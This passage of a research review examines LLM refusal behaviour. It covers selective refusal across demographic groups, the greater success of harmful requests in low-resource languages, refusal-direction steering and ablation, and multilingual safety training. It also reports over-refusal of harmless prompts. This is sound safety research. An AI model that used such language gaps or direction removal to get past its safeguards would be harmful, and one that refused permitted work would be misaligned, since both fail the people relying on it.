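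In the real data, these differences were mostly under 1 point. The largest in the published table was 1.16 points, for Llama 3 8B on prompts about physical disability. Small differences are expected because the test set, ToxiGen, is almost exactly half toxic and half harmless overall. The mix of toxic and harmless prompts would matter more in a less balanced test.

The paper's table labels a positive difference as over-protection of the group, but that doesn't follow from the formula. The difference measures how much the mix of prompts raised the group's rate. Comparing the groups' adjusted rates would show whether a model protects one group more than another.

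Comparing only harmless prompts avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% overall. One prompt that Llama 3 8B refused came from someone expressing pride in being Jewish. The prompts about each group still differ in other ways, so their content could explain some of the gap.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect people with disabilities less well than racial and religious groups. This conclusion rests mostly on Airavata, a model built for Hindi, which gave harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. A disability group was not clearly the worst protected in any other model, and DeepSeek-R1-7B's lowest rate was for mental disability. Most of these rates are below 1%, and they depend on which AI judge scores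 the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge put the overall rate of harmful answers at 0.11% and another at 1.12%.

### Changing only the group's name

A crossed design, which pairs every request with every group, removes composition effects. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 harmful requests, such as one for a dialogue that insults a group. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last with two safety settings.

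All the models showed *selective refusal*, which means refusing a harmful request about one group but answering it about another. Refusal rates were consistently high for requests about Mexicans, Jews and Muslims, and low for requests about Americans, Canadians, French people and Taoists. They were also higher for transgender people than for men and women in every model except GPT-4o.

The differences were statistically significant in every comparison except gender in GPT-4o (15 of 16). With thousands of answers in each comparison, even a small difference can be significant, so its size matters more. For a yes/no outcome, dividing the chi-square statistic by the number of answers gives the share of variation that is between groups. This study had three outcomes (refusal, partial refusal and compliance), so the result must be halved. By this calculation, the group's name accounts for 0.1%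 of the variation for gender in GPT-4o, 11% for gender in Llama, and between about 1% and 8% in the other comparisons.

These shares are mostly larger than those for stated identity, although the requests here were harmful and the models differ. Bias may not fully explain them. An invented conspiracy about Jews is probably more dangerous than one about Taoists, because people already believe and act on such claims about Jews. A model that takes this into account would refuse selectively. The low refusal rates are harder to defend, because they involve answering insulting requests, and that is hard to justify for any group.

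The three outcomes aren't equally reliable. Each model classified its own answers, except for those that contained standard refusal phrases. The labels agreed very well with those of human annotators on full refusals, but poorly on whether an answer was a partial refusal or compliance. The researchers also ran each request only once.

In tests with images, the results again depend on the model. *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about photographs of people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black, but four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked models to alter photographs and found that they refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight". Gemini refused less often than GPT and responded more consistently to repeated requests.

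### Audits that throw refusals away

Large gaps can also go unnoticed because of how researchers handle refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and described the person as American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, so nationality accounts for about 15% of the variation in its refusals. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, so the share falls to about 3% when all three models are combined.

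Many bias audits discard refusals before they score the remaining answers for prejudice, so they would miss this gap. Including the refusals doesn't help, because most scoring tools treat a polite refusal as unbiased. Llama 3.1, used as the judge, flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.4 times as often as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered this ratio to 2.0, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated than when refusals were left out. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group separately.

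Even a count of refusals can be wrong. In a second set of prompts, about what should be done for the person, Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The researchers' original search for phrases such as "I can't" missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because Llama had used a curly apostrophe. Without those 20, the refusal rate for North Koreans appeared to be 1.15 times the rate for Americans, rather than 1.76 times.

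## Does the model miss the harm in other languages, or recognise it and answer anyway?

A language share shows how much of the variation goes with the language, but not what a developer should change. When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba that it refuses in English, it may have failed to understand the request, understood it but failed to recognise the harm, or recognised the harm and answered anyway. The developer would need to improve the model's Yoruba in general in the first case, train it on what counts as harmful in Yoruba in the second, and perhaps just lower the threshold for refusing in the third, which is much less work. The refusal rate for harmful requests can be the same in all three cases.

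### Discrimination and willingness

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests may be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just be less willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates the two by counting refusals of both kinds of request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use the standard formulas:

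d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is discrimination, which is zero if the model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, and a higher value means the model is less willing to refuse.

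In this invented example, the model refuses 60% of harmful requests in both B and C:

| Language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 2% | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Language B | 60% | 0.1% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Language C | 60% | 15% | 1.3 | 0.4 |

In B, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as it does in English, but its threshold for refusing is higher. Lowering that threshold would restore the English refusal rates. In C, the threshold is the same as in English, but the model is much worse at distinguishing the two kinds of request. Lowering the threshold enough for the model to refuse 90% of harmful requests in C would also make it refuse about half of the harmless ones.

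The calculation needs both harmful and harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues' stereotype test, in which GPT-5.2 refused only in English, had no harmful prompts. The model could therefore be less likely to refuse in Swahili whatever the prompt, or better at identifying harmless prompts in that language.

Gupta and Tanwisuth applied the two measures to system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. They tested 13 models with 72 system prompts of eight kinds. Some told the model to answer directly, while others told it to prioritise refusing unsafe requests. After accounting for the other factors, the kind of system prompt explained 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% of that in d′. More detailed instructions also made models more willing to refuse but had no clear effect on discrimination.

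All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, and the average c fell from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's average, that change would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4.0% to 6.7%.

Discrimination depended mostly on the model. It ranged from 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Gemini and the two other frontier models received only 28 to 30 requests each. The labels are rough, since a human rater agreed with them on only 69% of 105 answers. The study did not compare languages, but it suggests that a stricter system prompt would help in a case like language B and do little in one like language C.

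### Refusals in 23 languages

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) published the rates needed for this calculation in real languages. They gave three small open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of the harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

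| Model | Languages | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | High-resource | 85.6% | 0.9% | 3.43 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Low-resource | 28.8% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | High-resource | 94.5% | 1.7% | 3.72 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Low-resource | 70.3% | 10.1% | 1.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | High-resource | 83.5% | 0.6% | 3.49 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Low-resource | 32.5% | 5.9% | 1.11 | 1.01 |

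All three models look more like language C than language B. Because z(H) equals d′/2 − c, the fall in refusals of harmful prompts can be split between discrimination (d′) and willingness to refuse (measured by c). Weaker discrimination accounts for 83% to 90% of the fall, and lower willingness to refuse accounts for the rest.

That is probably an overestimate, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, made errors in the low-resource languages. People checked 600 of those answers and found that it had labelled about 7% of the non-refusals as refusals. Correcting for this lowers the share due to discrimination to about 80% for Qwen, 70% for Gemma and 50% for Llama. Even so, lower willingness alone doesn't explain the gap in any of the three models.

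The averages also combine very different cases. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals did not distinguish between the two. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones, a d′ of 3.4, close to its average in high-resource languages.

As Gupta and Tanwisuth point out, this kind of d′ describes a model's refusals and doesn't directly measure whether the model recognises harm. A model could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts internally and still have a low d′ because it seldom acts on the difference. Finding out whether it makes that distinction requires looking at its internal activity.

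### What a refusal direction is

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations for many harmful and many harmless prompts, average each set and subtract:

r = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

The result, r, can be pictured as an arrow pointing from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. Researchers call it a *refusal direction* if it also affects whether the model refuses. To test this, they can add r to the activations while the model is running. If refusals then increase, r helps cause refusal. They can also score a new prompt by measuring how far along the arrow it lies.

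Suppose harmful English prompts score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. If the scores in another language are about 5 and −3, the two kinds of prompt are as far apart as in English, but the model answers most of the harmful ones because they score below 6, which would be a failure to act. If both kinds score about 3, the model isn't distinguishing them along this direction, which would be a failure to recognise the harm.

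Directions measured in real models are harder to interpret because harmful prompts usually lead to refusals, so a single direction can mix harm with refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* separates them in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its network at each step). In the middle layers, the harm direction was nearly the same in English and several Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The change that accompanied refusal was strongest in later layers and almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of 0.10 or less. In that model, at least, detecting harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, so it can detect harm and still fail to refuse.

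### Evidence that models miss the harm

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, attribute the gap between languages mainly to poor separation of harmful and harmless prompts. They translated a set of prompts into 13 languages. They call a language *safety-aligned* if models reliably refuse harmful requests in it. The refusal directions for safety-aligned languages were nearly parallel, and a direction from German or Thai strengthened refusal in the other languages about as well as one from English.

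The prompts separated more cleanly in some languages than in others. The researchers measured this with the *silhouette score*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two groups are compact and far apart. For Llama 3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English but 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. The harmful prompts that Llama answered lay between the two groups.

But the scores are a poor guide to which languages are unsafe. Yoruba scored 0.32, above German, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Yoruba also scored higher than German in Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that isn't well separated from the harmless ones. If so, the score doesn't measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts that their explanation relies on.

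Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found a better match with Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 0.046 | 87.9% |

Separation and refusal fall almost together. However, Ivanova measured separation at layer 30, where the English signal works best. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at about layers 20 to 25. Some of the apparent lack of separation could therefore come from measuring at the wrong layer.

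### Evidence that models register the harm

Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues, but measured whether harmful prompts could be told apart from harmless ones using the activations. They computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored prompts in all 23 languages along it. In most languages, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one at least 85% of the time (an AUC of at least 0.85), and even the lowest results in the low-resource languages were well above chance. However, harmful low-resource prompts scored lower than harmful English ones, much as in the example with scores of 5 and −3.

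An AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, so these results can be compared with the models' refusals. Qwen's refusals in the low-resource languages have a d′ of only 0.54, so its activations probably contain much more information about harm than its refusals reflect. The evidence for this is weaker for Gemma, whose refusals already have a d′ of 1.81.

This evidence is open to doubt because the harmful prompts came from red-teaming collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The two sets differ in topic and style as well as harm, so a direction could separate them by topic or style rather than by harm. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from two other collections, including MultiJail, but again paired them with harmless prompts from Alpaca.

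The Minionese benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues deals with most of this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one that has the same structure and differs in only a few phrases. With plain translations, a classifier trained on each language's activations could tell the two apart with an AUC of at least 0.85 in 13 of the 18 languages, including English, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili. In Swahili, Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful prompts and Aya-Expanse-8B failed to refuse 95%, even though their activations contained information that distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones.

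The models also refused much less often in the benchmark's third tier of languages (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili) than in its second (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese). Across all prompt forms, Llama and Aya each mostly refused in 75% of second-tier tests and 31% of third-tier tests, while Qwen did so in 88% and 50%. The classifiers showed no such drop, which is hard to explain if models refuse less only because they no longer detect harm.

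Even with matched pairs, a classifier might have learned only to detect particular words. If the harmful prompt contains "violence" where the harmless one has "peace", the classifier could separate the Swahili versions by the Swahili words for those two terms, whether or not the model treats violence as a reason to refuse.

By contrast, for Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lower tiers, the classifiers were close to chance in the later layers of all three models. When Ifebi and colleagues sorted the failures by type, most were "mixed", meaning that the signals for both harm and refusal were weak. A few in the lowest tier came from a weak harm signal alone. No failure combined a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal signal, so their data contain no case of a model fully registering the harm and answering anyway. However, the types depend on cut-offs that the researchers chose.

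### Where the results conflict

The disagreement over Yoruba can't come from the models, because both studies included Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Aziz and colleagues could still detect harm in Yoruba prompts, but they used the easier contrast between harmful prompts and Alpaca prompts. They also read activations from the middle of the network, before the later layers where Ifebi and colleagues saw the signal disappear. Both studies used machine translation, which might also have lost the few words that made some Minionese prompts harmful.

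Oppong and colleagues seem to contradict Aziz and colleagues more directly. Across their three models and four African languages, more than 10% of the English signal for harm remained in only one of the twelve combinations, Swahili in Llama. They calculated a direction within each language and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

share retained = (r in the other language · r in English) / (r in English · r in English)

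The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The share is 100% if the two directions are identical and 0% if they are unrelated.

A model with a low share in some language may still tell harmful from harmless prompts in it, but along a different direction. Minionese supports this reading, since the harm directions for its lowest tier were at nearly 90 degrees to the English ones, or almost unrelated. But even the best-resourced languages were 40 to 65 degrees away from English, and models refused reliably in those, so a model doesn't need to represent harm exactly as it does in English to refuse reliably.

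However, different measures can't explain all of the disagreement. In six of the twelve combinations, the share was below zero, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones along the English direction. Two of the six were Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5, at about −1% each. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher than harmless ones in both languages, also in Qwen2.5 and at almost the same layer (15 instead of 16).

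Two differences remain. Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone, and a direction averaged over ten languages may be less specific to English. Their harmful prompts also came from a different collection, Do-Not-Answer, and native speakers corrected the translations. Running both sets of prompts through both methods would show which difference matters. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the model breaks Amharic words into so many fragments that it may distort the measurements.

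The models' outputs provide some evidence too. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was about 1% in the four African languages, but this shows little without an English figure for comparison, and the measure has the same weakness as keyword scoring. A Swahili answer from Mistral is more informative. It was fluent, grammatical and harmful, so Mistral clearly understood the request, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it recognised the harm.

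### Does strengthening the signal restore refusal?

If a model detects harm but the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal, strengthening that signal should restore refusals. It did in these experiments, though the size of the effect varied widely. For the results from Ivanova and from Wang and colleagues, the table counts every harmful prompt that the model did not comply with as refused.

| Study | Model | Language | Refused before | Refused after |
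|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian | 76% | 99% |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Bashkir | 12% | 59% |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5-14B | Tajik | 8% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Yoruba | 42% | 72% |
| Aziz and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Yoruba | 67% | 90% |
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Yoruba | 44% | 87% |
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Yoruba | 21% | 33% |
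| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Amharic | 4% | 32% |

Ivanova treats the Bashkir and Tajik results as a sign that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model handles badly. That is fair, but a rise from about 10% to nearly 60% is still large, and it is within the range that Aziz and colleagues report as support for the opposite view, so the two papers differ more in emphasis than in their numbers. Ivanova also added the direction at the layer that works for English, and a different layer might have worked better for Bashkir and Tajik. She tested only one model, and used her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations.

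*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* supports the view that models recognise the harm but fail to act on it. It concludes that the refusal mechanism is present but doesn't activate in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, and it uses the English refusal direction to restore refusal without retraining.

The two Gemma rows for Yoruba show why results from different studies should be compared with care. Both teams used the same model and the same 572 harmful test prompts, but before any intervention one measured a refusal rate of 42% and the other 67%. The most likely reason is that they used different judges. Wang and colleagues translated the answers into English and scored them with WildGuard, a classifier built for this purpose, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which tended to overcount refusals. This 25-point difference is almost as large as the effect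 of the intervention.

Another problem is that these experiments may not show whether the model recognised the harm. Ivanova and Wang and colleagues added the direction to every prompt and reported the effect on harmful ones. Adding it could make a model more willing to refuse everything, as a strict system prompt does. More refusals in Tajik would then show only that the model can refuse in Tajik.

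Aziz and colleagues' test is more informative because it strengthened the signal only for prompts that a small classifier labelled harmful. They trained the classifier on the models' activations and gave it 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. On average, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Discrimination (d′), calculated as before, rose in all three models, from 0.54 to 1.16 for Qwen, 1.81 to 2.54 for Gemma and 1.11 to 1.46 for Llama, but stayed well below the 3.4 to 3.7 in high-resource languages.

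The failures that remained differed by model. For Gemma, 94% were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, so the harm was hard to read from the activations. For Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but Qwen still did not refuse, even with a stronger signal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused fewer than half of those. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. The same language can therefore need a different remedy in each model, so a developer would have to run this kind of test on each model before choosing a training method.

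### Requests that the model does not understand

A model can "recognise it and answer anyway" only if it gives an answer. Aziz and colleagues told their judge to count garbled or irrelevant text as not refusing, and Ivanova counted everything except a refusal as compliance. Some of the failures in both studies must therefore be nonsense, as many were in the Somali test. In Belarusian, where Ivanova also measured harmful answers, 24% of responses were not refusals but only 16% were harmful.

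*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested understanding separately, by checking whether models could identify the goal of each request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so for 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. The models looked safer in those languages, where the rate of harmful answers was 52.7%, compared with 64.3% in English.

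Poor understanding seems to explain the lower rate of harmful answers in lower-resource languages. When the models understood a request in those languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as they did to the same requests in English (71.0% and 67.9%). When they did not understand it, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages. These figures exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text. But over half of the answers to requests that the test counted as not understood were still harmful, so the test must have missed many cases in which the models understood enough to give a harmful answer.

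A harmless answer doesn't show that the model recognised the harm either. In a check of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model had avoided the request because of its language or had failed to produce a usable answer. Ifebi and colleagues could reliably detect harm from the activations of other small models in languages including Hindi, so even where harm is detectable, a safe-looking answer may not be a refusal. Separating the three causes would take a study that records, for each request, whether the model understood it, whether the harm was detectable in the activations and whether the model refused. None of these studies recorded all three.

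## What should multilingual safety training put first?

For languages that a model already understands, the best-supported first step is to train it on harmful requests in many languages at once, along with harmless requests that look similar. Such training has reduced attack success rates severalfold, even in some languages missing from the training data. Priorities after that depend on which failures remain and whom the developer most wants to protect.

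### A repair for each part of the variation

Each part of the variation suggests a different repair.

| Where the variation lies | What the developer sees | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Nearly every topic is less safe in Swahili | Safety data in Swahili across all topics |
| Group-by-request interaction | A few requests fail in Swahili but not in English | Examples of those requests in Swahili |
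| Request | The same requests fail in every language | Better training on those requests in every language |
| Wording and run-to-run | The answer changes with the phrasing, or from one run to the next | Many phrasings of each request, and tests with repeated runs |
| Judge or translation error | The failure disappears when a native speaker checks it | A better test |

Developers should check the test before they do any training. A developer who trained on MultiJail's mistranslated Bengali request about warming a car would teach the model to refuse a harmless question. Training aimed at a particular type of request would plausibly suit Claude Mythos Preview, since its failures clustered on illegal drugs and its safety differed little between languages.

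The table rests on the assumption that training mainly improves behaviour on inputs like its examples, which may be wrong. If English examples also teach a model to refuse in Swahili, closing a gap that affects all of Swahili may take little Swahili data. The remedy also depends on whether the model fails to detect the harm or detects it and answers anyway. A training experiment is needed to show which remedy works, because dividing the variance can only locate the failures.

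### Early training did little for low-resource languages

In 2024, the prospects for multilingual safety training looked poor. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, on human preferences about safe answers. They machine-translated this data into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also tested the chat version, which Meta had already trained for safety.

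| Training | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Every method helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language brought little benefit even in that language. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was pretraining, because the model had seen too little text in these languages for later training to build on.

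That conclusion fits the model they tested but may not apply to better ones. The rates in the table leave out irrelevant answers, and after fine-tuning the model gave relevant answers to only 28% of requests in low-resource languages and 38% in high-resource ones. Results from a model that seldom follows requests in Hausa are weak evidence about a model that usually does. *MPO* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in other preference-training methods, which mostly benefited high-resource languages and those where the model was already safe.

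### Four training mixtures in twelve European languages

Later experiments found much larger improvements, though in languages with more text. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with versions of Llama 3.1-8B and 70B that answered most harmful requests because their refusal direction had been removed. They then trained the models to refuse again with direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer, in this case always a refusal, more probable relative to the other.

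The researchers built 2,889 pairs of answers in each of twelve European languages and compared four mixtures of them. The table covers the six languages they class as low-resource: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. An AI judge scored correctness from 1 to 5 on short harmless tasks, such as rephrasing a text or writing a polite request.

| Training mixture | Pairs | 8B attack success | 8B correctness | 70B attack success | 70B correctness |
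|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.0% | 2.05 | 68.7% | 4.15 |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 1.14 | 9.1% | 3.48 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.8% | 1.59 | 5.2% | 3.55 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 1.63 | 2.9% | 3.71 |
| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 6.0% | 1.71 | 0.8% | 3.31 |
| Original Llama, for comparison | – | 18.5% | 2.67 | 4.4% | 4.01 |

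Every training mixture removed most of the harmful answers, so refusals learned in English carry over to these languages. They carried over less well in the 70B model. After English-only training, its attack success rate was 0.05% in English but 19.8% in Slovenian, and its average across low-resource languages was twice the original Llama's. The balanced mixture lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5%, which is consistent with a language-wide gap needing data in that language.

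For the 8B model, however, the balanced mixture led to the highest attack success of the four mixtures in low-resource languages, although the paper's text describes it as the best for both models.

The balanced mixture also has twelve times as many pairs as the English one, so the 70B model may have benefited from more examples rather than more languages. The fairest comparison is between the balanced mixture and the one without English, which are nearly the same size. In that comparison, the 70B model was safer with English included, while the 8B model was less safe. Only one result was published per mixture, so either difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

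Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of pairs for each. Training on English protected Polish, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian better than training on the language itself did. In Latvian, for example, attack success was 6.2% after training on English and 8.1% after training on Latvian. For Czech and Slovenian, training on the language itself worked better. Training also carried over better between related languages. After training on Polish, for example, attack success was 5.6% in Czech but 19.6% in Latvian.

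These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that a weak language needs its own safety data. But attack success alone makes the English-only 8B model look better than it was, because a refusal in English counts as safe even though it is of little use to a Slovak speaker who can't read it. Before training, the model replied in the language of the prompt 84% of the time in the low-resource languages, and English-only training cut this to 47%.

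### The cost in correctness and false refusals

In low-resource languages, the safest mixture for the 70B model also lowered its correctness score the most, from 4.15 to 3.31. In Latvian, the score fell from 4.04 to 2.58. The model's scores on a multilingual multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so it had probably not forgotten much. The 8B model was already poor at the harmless tasks and became worse with every mixture. Translating the task into English and the answer back improved its results in low-resource languages, but helped the 70B model little.

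Small differences in correctness deserve little weight. Several sets of scores, including those for the 8B model before training in the low-resource languages, are identical in the correctness and fluency tables, which suggests a copying error.

The experiment did not measure false refusals. All the training requests were harmful and every preferred answer was a refusal, so a model that learned to refuse everything would have scored perfectly on safety. Refusals of the harmless tasks could explain some of the loss in correctness, but the published scores don't separate them from poor answers.

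The training data was also uneven across topics. Each language had 350 pairs about violent crime and 350 about indiscriminate weapons, but only 35 about suicide and self-harm. An average attack success rate could therefore hide the results for a topic that the training barely covered.

### Training with harmless twins

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, measured both kinds of error. They replaced the harmful phrases in harmful English prompts with labelled gaps, such as one for an illegal substance. They then translated the remaining text and filled the gaps with either harmful or harmless content. Each harmful prompt therefore had harmless counterparts in the same language with nearly the same wording.

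They trained several small open models on this data in 44 languages, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The test prompts came from a separate collection and covered 60 languages. The table compares three models before training and after both stages.

| Model | Attack success | Harmless twins refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
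| Llama 3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Attack success fell by more than 85% in all three models, but the effect on refusals of harmless prompts varied. Apertus refused fewer than before, while Olmo refused seven times as many. Fine-tuning alone had raised the refusal rate on these prompts to 28.4% for Olmo and 14.1% for Llama, and DPO then reversed some or most of the increase. All three models became worse at maths, which the researchers suspect was partly due to the general instructions they mixed into the training data.

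The false refusal rates may be overestimates, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. On OR-Bench, another test of supposedly harmless prompts that look harmful, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. But Neuwinger and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts really are harmful, so a perfect model would refuse about 20% of them.

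The improvement was similar in languages that were not among the 44 used for training. This is good evidence that a developer can narrow a language-wide gap without data in every language. However, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) concludes that a model can't reliably apply what it learns from high-resource data to other languages without examples in them, and the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion about training in English. The 44 languages may cover enough scripts and language families for the improvement to carry over to others. But the main results of the 44-language study compare models before and after training, so they don't show how much of the improvement the same amount of English data would have produced.

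Neuwinger and colleagues' tests of existing models support training on varied wording. On one of their two test sets, paraphrases got past each of the seven models more often than the main translation did, by up to 3.7 percentage points. The prompts also had gaps that could be filled with different content, and changing that content mattered more. Prompts that drew unsafe answers with only some of their fillings produced at least 60% of all unsafe answers, and testing one filling per prompt missed about half of the prompts that could draw one. A developer who trains on only the exact prompt that drew an unsafe answer could therefore leave many close variants unaddressed.

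The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and an explanation of the harm. Llama 3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless but alarming-looking prompts in one test after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The experiments used English prompts, but multilingual training sets may well cause the same unnecessary refusals if they repeat stock phrases in every language.

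### Can safety measures backfire in some languages?

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, claims that a safety measure can work in one language and do harm in another. Fukui simulated conversations among ten AI characters under growing pressure to accept coercion, and instructed some or all of them to refuse and to protect vulnerable people. As more characters received the instruction, an index of "collective pathology" fell in English but rose in Japanese. Across 16 languages, the instruction lowered the index in eight and raised it or had no effect in the other eight.

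Fukui's study doesn't support a conclusion about safety training, because Fukui changed only the system prompt and trained no models. The study's index adds the rates of private monologue and sexual vocabulary and subtracts the rate of protective vocabulary, using a different word list for each language. A character who names a sexual act to object to it could raise the index. The English effect appeared in all three models tested, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model.

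The paper is also inconsistent about the instruction used in the non-English conditions, describing it in one place as English and in another as translated. If it was in English, the Japanese result may partly reflect the mismatch between an English instruction and a Japanese conversation. The study is a good reason to test system prompts in each language, but it does little to justify avoiding multilingual safety training.

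### Training on the pairs that fail

When a request fails only in certain languages, the obvious fix is to train on those pairs of request and language. Zhang and colleagues propose fine-tuning on the pairs with high τ, their measure of the interaction between request and language. They leave the experiment to future work, so only their measurements support this fix.

The list of pairs is fairly stable. When the researchers refitted their statistical model with different random seeds, 90 of the 100 highest values stayed on the list. But the list changes with the reference language, and it includes some mistranslations. Training on a few dozen prompts could also teach a model to refuse anything that resembles them.

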